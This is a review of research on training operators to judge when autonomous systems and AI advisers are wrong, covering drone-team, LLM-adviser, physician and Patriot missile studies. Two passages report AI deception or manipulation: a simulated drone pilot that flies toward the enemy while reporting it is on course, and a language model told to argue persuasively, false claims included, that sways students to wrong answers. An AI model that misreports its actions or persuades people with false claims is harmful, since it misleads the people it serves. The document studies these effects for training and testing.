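Some autonomous systems will work with several people who have to give them information as well as watch them. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Two participants in each team acted as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room who followed a script and communicated by text. This let the researchers make the "program" fail in the same way for every team.

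Each team saw a slide presentation, flew a 40-minute training mission and then flew five more of the same length. Ten teams received ordinary training. Another ten received "calibration training", in which they learned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, so they would have to be persistent. During their training mission, the pilot was slow to answer and a researcher prompted them to send the message again. The last ten teams received "coordination training", in which the pilot set an example by asking for information and passing it on after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60.

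Later, the pilot failed in three ways. It repeatedly misunderstood a message, applied the wrong speed and height, and finally, in a simulated cyberattack, flew toward an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Johnson and colleagues expected calibration training to help with these failures, but it made no significant difference. Teams with coordination training overcame more of the failures than teams with ordinary training. They also photographed targets more efficiently and were quicker to share information before anyone asked. None of the training helped when equipment failed, for example when the photographer lost her flight data, perhaps because those failures required teams to find new ways to pass information along.

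One explanation is that the main difficulty was correcting the automated pilot's mistakes, not spotting them. Only the pilot could steer the aircraft, so a team that noticed a mistake still had to get the right message to the pilot. Coordination training gave teams better habits for doing that. In a real aircraft, a safety pilot on board could take control, and knowing when to do so might matter more than good communication.

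Calibration training affected trust. Teams that received it agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" about as much after the last mission as after the first, and by the end they trusted it more than either of the other groups did. A longer questionnaire showed no such difference. Johnson and colleagues interpret the stable ratings as a sign of better calibration, but this is doubtful because a five-point agreement rating cannot be compared with the pilot's actual failure rate. The training may have made trust more accurate or given people a reason to excuse a bad pilot.

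Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, measured people's trust in an automated system while they worked with it. The experiment did not compare training methods, but its results are relevant to training design. Twenty-eight participants used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The system suggested flight paths, and the quality of its suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could change their trust rating at any time by pressing a key.

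When participants looked at the suggestions before deciding, they accepted good ones well over twice as often as poor ones. But in missions that began with poor suggestions, people accepted good ones little more than a third as often as in missions that began with good suggestions. The software may have contributed to this, because each suggested path began where the drone had been when the suggestion appeared, so even a good suggestion could send a drone backwards. Still, instructors who begin with a series of failures should check that trainees haven't started to reject the machine's good decisions too.

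### Trust ratings and the failures people catch

These experiments measured trust and performance separately, and the two often diverged:

| Experiment | Comparison | Trust ratings | Handling of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Earlier wrong diagnosis, against none | Lower | Fewer people followed wrong advice |
| Wang and colleagues | Takeover practice, against basic instructions | No difference | Faster, smoother takeovers |
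| Johnson and colleagues | Calibration training, against ordinary training | Higher at the end on one question | No clear difference |
| Johnson and colleagues | Coordination training, against ordinary training | No clear difference | Overcame more of the pilot's failures |

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied how 26 drivers, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, reacted when it failed. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* reports that drivers' mental models influenced their reactions, but their trust did not. Hartzler and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between trust ratings and how well the mission went, although people who reported more trust were more likely to accept suggestions without reading them.

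A test programme that judged its training by trust ratings could therefore choose the wrong method. Counting the failures that operators catch is better but can also mislead. Reyes, the operator who expects 90% success on every run, steps in at random on 200 of 1,000 runs and catches 20 of the 100 failures. If training makes her nervous and she steps in on 400 runs, still at random, she will catch 40. Training would appear to have doubled her success if the experiment counted only the failures she caught. But she would also interrupt 360 good runs, up from 180, and would be no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

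Bahner and colleagues counted missed faults and wrong repairs, but not how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Their trained students opened more readings, so they were probably better informed and not just more suspicious. Also recording the rejected correct diagnoses would be an easy way to confirm this or rule it out.

Researchers could also ask operators to predict when an AI will be wrong. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people to sort simulated ships into friendly, uncertain and suspect. After each scenario, participants answered true-or-false questions about it and stated their confidence in each answer. On average, their confidence slightly exceeded their accuracy. Participants have worked alone so far, but the researchers plan to add an AI teammate that estimates its own reliability.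 Participants could then also predict that teammate's errors.

### From student volunteers to test crews

The graduates who took the repair test in the Digital Tutor's trial seem to have been unusually able. Controlled experiments have a big advantage here because researchers assign people to groups at random and change only the training, so differences in ability should largely even out. The main doubt is whether results from students at a desk also apply to crews in a test programme.

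Using students may be less of a problem than it seems, since experts also show automation bias. Reichenbach and colleagues' students had to pass a test in manual diagnosis to take part, so they knew something about the job. But they lacked years of domain expertise, which might help a veteran pilot spot an unfamiliar failure or lead her to misjudge a sound manoeuvre. An experiment with students can't show which happens more often.

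The artificial failure rates matter more. The aid failed on three of the 14 faults in Bahner and colleagues' test, and Reichenbach and colleagues' students saw at most 20 correct diagnoses in a row. A system that fails in 1% of runs succeeds about 99 times for every failure. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust fell sharply after an early failure and then partly recovered as the aid kept working. Students who had seen the failure kept checking thoroughly for the whole session, but the session lasted only two hours, so the experiments don't show whether the habit would survive months of good performance by the aid.

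The life-support simulation also made checking unusually easy. Every reading needed to expose a wrong diagnosis was one click away, and the students had learned what each reading meant. An operator supervising a learned component may have only a few seconds to check it and no display showing why the component chose a manoeuvre. Training her to check would then achieve little unless the designers also gave her the information she needs to do it.

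Finally, experimenters know in advance which failures participants will meet, while operators of a new system will also face failures that nobody has found yet. A test team could imitate this by leaving a few known failures out of the lessons and using them only to assess crews in the simulator. If trained crews caught the failures they had practised but missed the withheld ones as often as untrained crews did, the team would know that its training had taught a list of faults rather than a more general skill.

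## Experiments on teaching people when an AI adviser is wrong

In the life-support experiments, researchers planted the aid's failures. AI models that learn from data also fail in ways nobody planned, and their users have to discover the pattern. For example, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fail at tasks people find easy, such as counting the letters in a common word, and succeed at tasks people find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "jagged frontier".

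A pilot with a new autonomous wingman faces much the same problem as someone who takes advice from one of these models. Both may know the job well, but they have to learn an unfamiliar pattern of errors quickly, and their experience of other people is a poor guide to it. The comparison is limited because most experiments with AI advisers use quiz questions or single decisions at a desk, where the situation doesn't change while the participant thinks and nobody has to take over the controls. These experiments can show how people learn to predict a machine's errors, but not whether they could act on a prediction within seconds.

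### Turning errors into lessons

Researchers have developed a procedure for teaching people where a model fails:

1. They run the model on a large set of questions with known answers and separate its errors from its correct answers.
2. Software looks for groups of questions on which the model often fails, and describes in plain language what each group has in common.
3. The researchers turn each description into a guideline, such as not using the AI for a certain kind of equation. They teach people the guidelines and let them practise.
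4. They test whether the lesson helped.

Hussein Mozannar and two colleagues proposed in 2022 that well-chosen examples could teach people when to defer to a model. In 2023, Mozannar and a larger team added rules in plain language and were the first to carry out the whole procedure. According to *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), people classified images more accurately with an image-recognition model after the lesson, but people who answered exam questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, did no better than before.

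Stringham and colleagues went through the procedure to find out which step had failed. They began by defining what makes a group of questions worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

In the earlier example, Holt steps in on hard runs, which include 108 successes and 92 of the system's 100 failures. If he follows this rule strictly, he catches 92% of the failures, which is the rule's coverage. He also catches 92 ÷ 108 = 0.85 failures for each good run he interrupts, which is its error ratio. A vague rule, such as avoiding all complex problems, can have high coverage but a low error ratio.

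Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model got at least one question in three wrong. That threshold is too high for a reliable autonomous system. If a system fails only in heavy rain, and in 20% of those runs, heavy rain has an error ratio of 0.25 and would not count as worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues accept that rare failures and high stakes may call for a lower threshold.

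### The step that failed

GPT-3.5-turbo's errors formed groups that people could learn. Its error ratio was above 0.5 in every mathematics subject that Stringham and colleagues checked, and in two health subjects that together contained 36.7% of its health errors.

They also looked at 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it required. GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups worth teaching, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2%. The comparison leaves out one skill with 0% accuracy. Two models are too few to show a trend, but improving a model may leave errors that are harder to teach because they are scattered across many kinds of problem.

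Describing the groups was the weak step. Stringham and colleagues tried four automatic methods and had another language model score each description from 1 to 5 for how well it matched a known group. These scores closely agreed with a human's. The method from 2023 never scored above 3.25. A simpler method, giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, usually scored higher, reaching as high as 4.47.

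A description that scores 3 can easily mislead. One description, "requires addition of fractions", scored 3 although the skill also included subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. Someone who learned this description would avoid the AI when adding fractions but still rely on it when dividing them.

Although poor descriptions probably contributed to the failure in 2023, Stringham and colleagues repeated the lesson with the same descriptions and changed how they measured success. The earlier study measured how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. But a person may know that the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer, just as Holt gains nothing by predicting a failure if he would do worse by hand. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question.

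Twenty people answered the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and 18 of them improved. Those without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the others. The results varied greatly by subject:

| Subject of the question | Correct before the lesson | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| No match with any taught pattern | 0% | 63% |
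| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Accuracy rose in ten of the 15 categories and fell in four. Nearly all the categories that improved were named in the lesson. In those that got worse, people seem to have applied the lesson's descriptions to questions they didn't fit. An operator could make the same mistake if she learned that a wingman struggles with "crossing targets" and then distrusted it whenever two aircraft came near each other.

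The percentages for single subjects are based on few answers, so they are imprecise. There was also no control group, and some people may have improved simply because they saw the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried paid online workers, but only two of the six in a pilot seemed to understand the task. Even after the lesson, some participants' accuracy was as low as 25%.

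### Learning from immediate feedback

People can also learn a model's error pattern without a lesson if they find out after each of its answers whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then reported which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour in fact had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

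The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence related to its accuracy differently in each. The best confidence cutoff for separating right answers from wrong ones was 50% in one group, 75% in a group with an overconfident AI, and 25% in a group with an underconfident AI. In the last group the scale was reversed, so the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high.

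In the first three groups, accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials to 86–88% in the last ten. In the group with the reversed scale, it rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people never really learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% of the others. Most people can apparently learn to discount exaggerated signals from a machine, but many struggle with signals that mean the opposite of what they expect.

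Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks it is to be right, then

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly she responds to the AI's stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. In the overconfident group, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.55 to about 2.8. The participant considers the AI equally likely to be right or wrong when log(c ÷ (1 − c)) = −b ÷ w. Someone with these average values would therefore start by believing the AI whenever its stated confidence was above about 25%, and end with a threshold of about 66%, most of the way to the best threshold of 75%.

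Participants learned to tell the adviser's correct answers from its wrong ones, but the conditions were very favourable for learning. Each person saw about 25 errors in 50 trials, and the experiment typically took nine minutes. An operator whose system fails in 1% of runs would need about 2,500 runs to see as many.

Operators deciding whether to take over also need to know how far to trust their own judgement, and feedback is less effective at teaching this. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They were still far too certain during 100 trials with immediate feedback. They then practised with an AI that showed them its own prediction after each judgement, and finally worked alone. Only participants whose AI had given cautious probabilities became better calibrated, mainly because they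 became more cautious themselves. They were not clearly better than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

### Advice without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people didn't find out whether they or the AI was right. Participants answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as on day ten? (The correct answer is day nine, not day five.) Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. After each discussion, they could change their answer.

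In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The adviser persuaded 95% of them in the fifth discussion if it had been right in the first four, and still persuaded 61% if it had been wrong in all four. The second experiment gave 128 other students no feedback, and the adviser persuaded 90% after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

The third experiment is the most informative because Jones and colleagues assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. They also compared discussions with a "hint" that gave only the adviser's answer. The last question was one that the student had answered correctly and confidently, and the adviser always supported the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to it:

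| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without it, the adviser's record made no significant difference.

The first column shows that students who knew from feedback that the adviser had been right four times were more likely to follow its wrong advice than students who had received no feedback (67% against 38% after a discussion). The feedback gave them a success rate, which helps with calibration, but didn't show them which questions the adviser would get wrong. An operator who watches a new system succeed in 50 runs is in the same position, and she may be unprepared for its first failure.

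Discussions also misled more students than hints did. Overall, 42% of students accepted a wrong answer when the adviser could argue for it, compared with 17% when it only gave the answer. Explanations from a machine can therefore make people worse at spotting its errors. This was an unusually harsh test, because Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to persuade people and allowed it to make false claims. A wingman that displays the reasons for its route has no such instructions, but those reasons could still sound convincing when its assessment of the situation is wrong.

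Knowing the subject helped people somewhat to resist wrong advice. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the adviser would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, compared with 60% if they were 90% confident. This is encouraging for veteran pilots, although most people gave way even when they were confident.

### When feedback doesn't change beliefs

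People don't always respond to feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Participants left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

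On average, people changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, recommends. That average includes cases where people didn't change their estimates at all. When they did change them, they moved by about 95% of the recommended amount.

Some of the unchanged estimates were probably sensible. Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already watched it give ten answers. One more correct answer should raise her estimate to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%, and an error should lower it to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. She might reasonably not report a change of two points. With a very reliable system, almost every run is a success that should barely change the operator's estimate.

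But rounding doesn't explain everything. Some participants never changed their estimates within any task, even though their feedback was just as surprising as everyone else's. At the end of each task, their estimates were still 29.5 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, while everyone else's average gap had shrunk from 30.5 points to 21.1.

Biswas and colleagues point out that people's beliefs may also change without changing their behavior, though they didn't test this directly. The second experiment by Jones and colleagues gives a hint of this. Students who received no feedback still rated the consistently wrong adviser as less accurate than the consistently right one, but they followed both equally often. A crew could likewise report a system's weakness in the debriefing and then fail to allow for it on the next flight.

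Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If participants had expected the success rates they had just seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they may have had good reason to expect a lower success rate, but their bids still varied much less than the AI's success rate did.

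It made no significant difference whether the failures came on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants had clearly noticed how often the AI failed, but an average bid can't show whether they also learned which diagrams it would get wrong.

### Doctors with training in AI

Doctors in these experiments, like test pilots, know their job well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

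Doctors who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The advice was wrong in half of the second group's cases, so if the other half were unaffected, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used it.

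The trial shows that the course did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice. It can't show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. The course also covered language models in general, so it was more like the general warning in the life-support experiments than a lesson on one system's particular weaknesses.

Domain expertise also helps people resist wrong advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

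*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with 72 doctors who already had training in AI. All could consult a newer ChatGPT model, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on the current case. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

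The traffic light provides resolution directly, so the doctor doesn't need to learn where the model fails. The trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the overall accuracy figure, and it doesn't show whether doctors would do better after the light was removed. A test team could similarly use independent software to rate each of a wingman's decisions, but the crew would then also have to learn when that software was wrong.

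### Explanation, examples and feedback in a real test

None of these experiments directly compares explanations, examples and outcome feedback, but the evidence is strongest for feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record mattered only when participants received feedback. Feedback alone taught most of Li and Steyvers' participants what the AI's confidence meant. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ahn and others as evidence that feedback can affect trust more than making a model's reasoning understandable does.

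Feedback seems to build resolution only when people can connect it to a visible clue. Li and Steyvers' participants could see the stated confidence and learned which answers to doubt. The students in the other experiments had no such clue and learned only how often the adviser had been right. A description of the model's weaknesses can point people to a clue, but a wrong or vague description does harm. Examples are probably most useful for showing where a description applies. Stringham and colleagues' participants misjudged this, but their study didn't test whether examples would help.

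A test programme can readily give feedback on outcomes that instruments can measure. If a range tracks every aircraft, the crew can find out within minutes whether the wingman followed the right target. Feedback is slower and less certain when people have to judge whether the wingman did what the job required. The shortage of failures is a bigger obstacle, but a trainee could easily practise predicting the outcomes of dozens of recorded runs in a day.

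Good descriptions are harder to supply, because a short test log can contain convincing patterns by chance. Suppose a system has failed ten times, and testers check 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as cloud or a weak radio link, each present in half of all runs. If none of the conditions is related to the failures, the chance that at least nine of the ten failures share the same value of a particular condition is 22 ÷ 1,024, or about 2%. But if the 30 conditions are independent, the chance of at least one such pattern is 1 − (1 − 0.0215)³⁰, or 48%. Testers should therefore check a pattern on new runs before they teach it to anyone.

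Most of this feedback stops when the system enters service, because nobody then tracks every target or reviews every decision. Crews would be more like the students who never learned the right answers and kept following an adviser that was always wrong. Regular sessions with recent recordings, including some from the latest software version, would restore some of the feedback.

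## Case investigations: Patriot missile crews and a self-driving test car

Accident investigations show how trained operators perform in real jobs, with lives at stake. Unlike experimenters, though, investigators don't know in advance what the machine will get wrong, and they can't compare trained operators with untrained ones. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because nobody had taught them about a weakness that earlier tests had revealed. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while its operator, who knew the system well, was looking down at her phone.

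### Eleven engagements in Iraq

Patriot combines radar, computers and launchers to find aircraft and missiles, identify them and shoot down the hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

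John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Laboratory's review of the 2003 incidents. The reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified, so most public information about the incidents comes from Hawley and his colleagues.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Three aircrew died. In the first friendly-fire incident, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

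After that, commanders had units put their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until someone had checked the target again. Then radar interference made a Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

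According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. This was a gap in system expertise, because nobody would have learned what "ready" meant on this system in automatic mode from years of experience in air defence.

Most accounts of the case give a figure of 18%, which is two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The figure also leaves out every friendly aircraft that the crews did not engage, so it doesn't show how dangerous Patriot was to a friendly aircraft flying past.

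### What the crews had not learned

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the developers never fully dealt with the problem in later software and that information about it did not reach operator training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the system's mistakes, but no test checked whether they could. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of firing early and trusting the system without question.

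The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills", in which a crew repeats a fixed procedure until it is fast and reliable. Drills are a good way to learn to set up a launcher, because the steps are the same every time. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, call the skill that drills produce "routine expertise" and contrast it with "adaptive expertise", the ability to recognise an abnormal situation and work out how to respond.

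When the display labels an object as a ballistic missile, a crew with routine expertise carries out the engagement procedure quickly and correctly. A crew with adaptive expertise can do that too, but also notices if the object is flying too slowly for a missile or if no other radar has picked it up. An exercise in which every label is correct doesn't reveal this difference, and Hawley reports that the Army mainly assessed its crews on routine drills.

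The drills may have stayed in place partly because the Army usually designs courses from a list of the tasks each soldier must perform. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, argue that such lists pay little attention to critical decisions and to the points where crew members must coordinate. Deciding whether to trust the machine's output is easy to overlook because it has no fixed steps.

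Hawley and Mares also distinguish a certified crew from a qualified one. Soldiers told them that the entry-level certificate for Patriot crews amounted to a learner's permit. One battalion expected new arrivals to earn it within 180 days and reach the highest level within 270. By comparison, Israel took at least 31 months to fully certify a Patriot control officer, and American air traffic controllers on long-distance routes took 28 to 40 months.

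Hawley and Mares conclude from this and earlier research that even entry-level expertise takes at least about 5,000 hours to develop. That minimum is probably too high, given how well some accelerated courses have worked in other technical jobs. The Israeli and air traffic figures show how long those organisations take, but they don't establish how quickly people could learn.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on. Hawley and Mares agree but warn against simply replaying the two incidents of 2003. Crews who practised only those could come to believe they had seen everything that could go wrong. Instructors should present the two incidents as examples of a much larger class.

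### The 2006 test of new software

After the 2003 incidents, the Army developed a software update, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the faults that the war had exposed, and ran an operational test of it in 2006. The test also included a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which was meant to give the battalion a better picture of the air battle. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the two people in a van who had been making them. Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the test.

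The crews trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. They completed the planned training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley writes that they fell short because the trainers cared more about holding events than about what the crews could do afterwards, gave too little attention to the air battle itself, set inadequate standards, used unsuitable methods and gave poor feedback. The team considered this a serious problem because results from badly prepared crews would be invalid and would not show how much the new software and command post had improved Patriot.

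In the test itself, crews again shot at friendly aircraft far too often. Conditions that lead to such mistakes, including lost tracks and broken network links, were common. Hawley saw planners rewrite many test events to work around what the crews could not do. This makes a test easier to finish but removes the difficult situations it most needs to include. He calls the result a "hollow test", borrowing the US government audit office's term for a test that takes place as required but adds little knowledge about the system.

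The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), which is independent of Hawley's team, reached a similar conclusion about the crews. In its report for the 2007 fiscal year, DOT&E found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. A shortage of simulators also weakened the test. A year earlier, DOT&E had pointed out that the Army had only one of the kind needed to feed the system realistic targets, which was not enough for a robust evaluation of a whole battalion.

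According to Hawley, the request to release the software largely ignored the crews' problems, partly for bureaucratic reasons. When a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it before the Army releases the system. The evaluators could report the crews' problems, but they judged that they had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training, and nobody had to reply to their reports.

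### Why questionnaires were not enough

Hawley found that testers in 2006 saw operators' performance as secondary and thought they could mostly cover it with questionnaires. This approach is weak because operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

Suppose testers ask two crews whether the display gave them enough information to identify a target. The first crew doesn't know that Patriot can mistake an aircraft for a missile. It saw a missile symbol and fired, so it answers yes. The second crew knows about the problem and answers no, because it wanted to check the target's earlier altitude and couldn't find it. The less expert crew rates the system higher, so ratings could fall as training improves.

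Questionnaires are still useful for things operators can notice themselves, such as fatigue or a confusing control. For everything else, testers need to compare what the crew believed with what happened. They can simply ask each crew, right after a run, what the system did and why, then check the answers against the recorded data. The errors would show gaps in knowledge that the crews could not have reported themselves.

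Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems from least harmful (1) to most harmful (8). They ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most harmful, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias, which the Laboratory had blamed for the 2003 incidents, was second least harmful, with an average of 3.0. Soldiers who specialised in the system seemed to worry more about automation bias, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

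Automation bias may have become less of a problem by 2019, since the Army accepted after 2003 that the system could be wrong and began teaching crews how to query it. But the ranking can't confirm this, because people who follow a machine too readily seldom notice that they are doing it. The soldiers did recognise that they didn't fully understand Patriot, and a survey can reveal that kind of gap, but it can't identify what they don't understand.

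### Better crews or better software?

A test programme can last for months, during which crews gain practice and developers update the software. Suppose that in March, crews using the old software handle 60% of difficult scenarios correctly. In August, after extra training and with new software, they handle 80%. Either the software or the training could explain the whole improvement, a problem statisticians call confounding. Similarly, a poor score can come from a bad system or from crews who haven't learned to use it.

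More runs of the same kind wouldn't help. A thousand in March and a thousand in August would measure the improvement very precisely but reveal nothing about its cause. To find that out, testers need to try both kinds of crew with both versions. The results might look like this:

| Share of scenarios handled correctly | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Crews with standard training | 60% | 62% |
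| Crews with extra training | 66% | 80% |

In this example, the new software adds only two percentage points for crews with standard training but 14 for crews with extra training. Most of the improvement appears only when the software and training both change, perhaps because the software offers new information that only well-trained crews know how to use. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the 20 points is due to the software. A test that used only crews with standard training would suggest that the software was almost worthless.

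If testing both versions is too expensive, comparing trained and untrained crews on the new version would at least show how much the training helps. Testers should assign crews to the two groups at random and freeze the software until they finish. They would need about 100 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 62% and 80%. In practice they would need more, because runs by the same crew tend to have similar results. For the same reason, a few crews completing dozens of runs each are a poor substitute for a larger number of crews.

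Testers can also require crews to reach a set standard before the test begins. Hawley argues that planners must verify what crews can do, not just which courses they have finished. Hawley and Mares want to define the standard as success in benchmark scenarios of known difficulty. Crews need to face many of these scenarios, because a weak crew can pass a short assessment by chance. If the pass mark is eight scenarios out of ten, a crew that can handle only 60% of them still has a 17% chance of passing. If the pass mark is 32 out of 40, that chance falls below 1%.

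Dropping the crews that fail would leave a sample more skilled than the crews who will use the system. It would be better to train the failing crews further and to report how many failed and how long they needed, because the amount of training ordinary soldiers require is an important result of the test.

The benchmark scenarios must also be new to the crews. Hawley and Mares report that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same people, because they recognise it and start to tailor their actions to it. In a later Patriot test, the crew knew in advance about a simulated cyberattack, and DOT&E concluded that the data on the operators' response were biased. Hawley adds that mistakes like those of 2003 still happen in tests of new software, particularly when events depart from the script.

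Testers should therefore withhold some scenarios from training, just as they might withhold some known failures. The withheld scenarios must be as difficult for an untrained crew as the training scenarios, or scores on the two sets won't be comparable.

These preparations take time, so they need to start well before the operational test. DOT&E recommended in 2008 that the Army try out Patriot tactics and training in separate experiments first. A flaw in the training would then ruin an experiment rather than the Army's only chance to test the system.

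### The case for testing with ordinary crews

The argument against training test crews to such a high standard is that they would no longer be typical users. If the Army had sent specially trained crews to the PDB-6 test, it might never have learned that the software needed more expertise than its soldiers had. In the example above, a commander who expected 80% would get 62%.

Patriot's history strengthens this argument. Hawley describes constant turnover in its units, with the Army moving people on before they had mastered the job. Test crews could have reached a standard that operational units could not realistically match or maintain.

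But if standard crews do badly in a test, the Army can't tell whether to change the software or the training. The test also usually happens only once, and the same crews might do better after a year of using the system. Testers therefore need specially trained crews to find out what the system can do and standard crews to find out what it would do if the Army changed nothing else, and they should report the two sets of results separately.

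The 80% result is a reasonable forecast if the Army has paid for the extra training and will keep crews in their posts long enough to benefit. If the training is only planned, the 62% result is safer, and the decision to put the system into service should depend on whether the training takes place.

### The test car in Tempe

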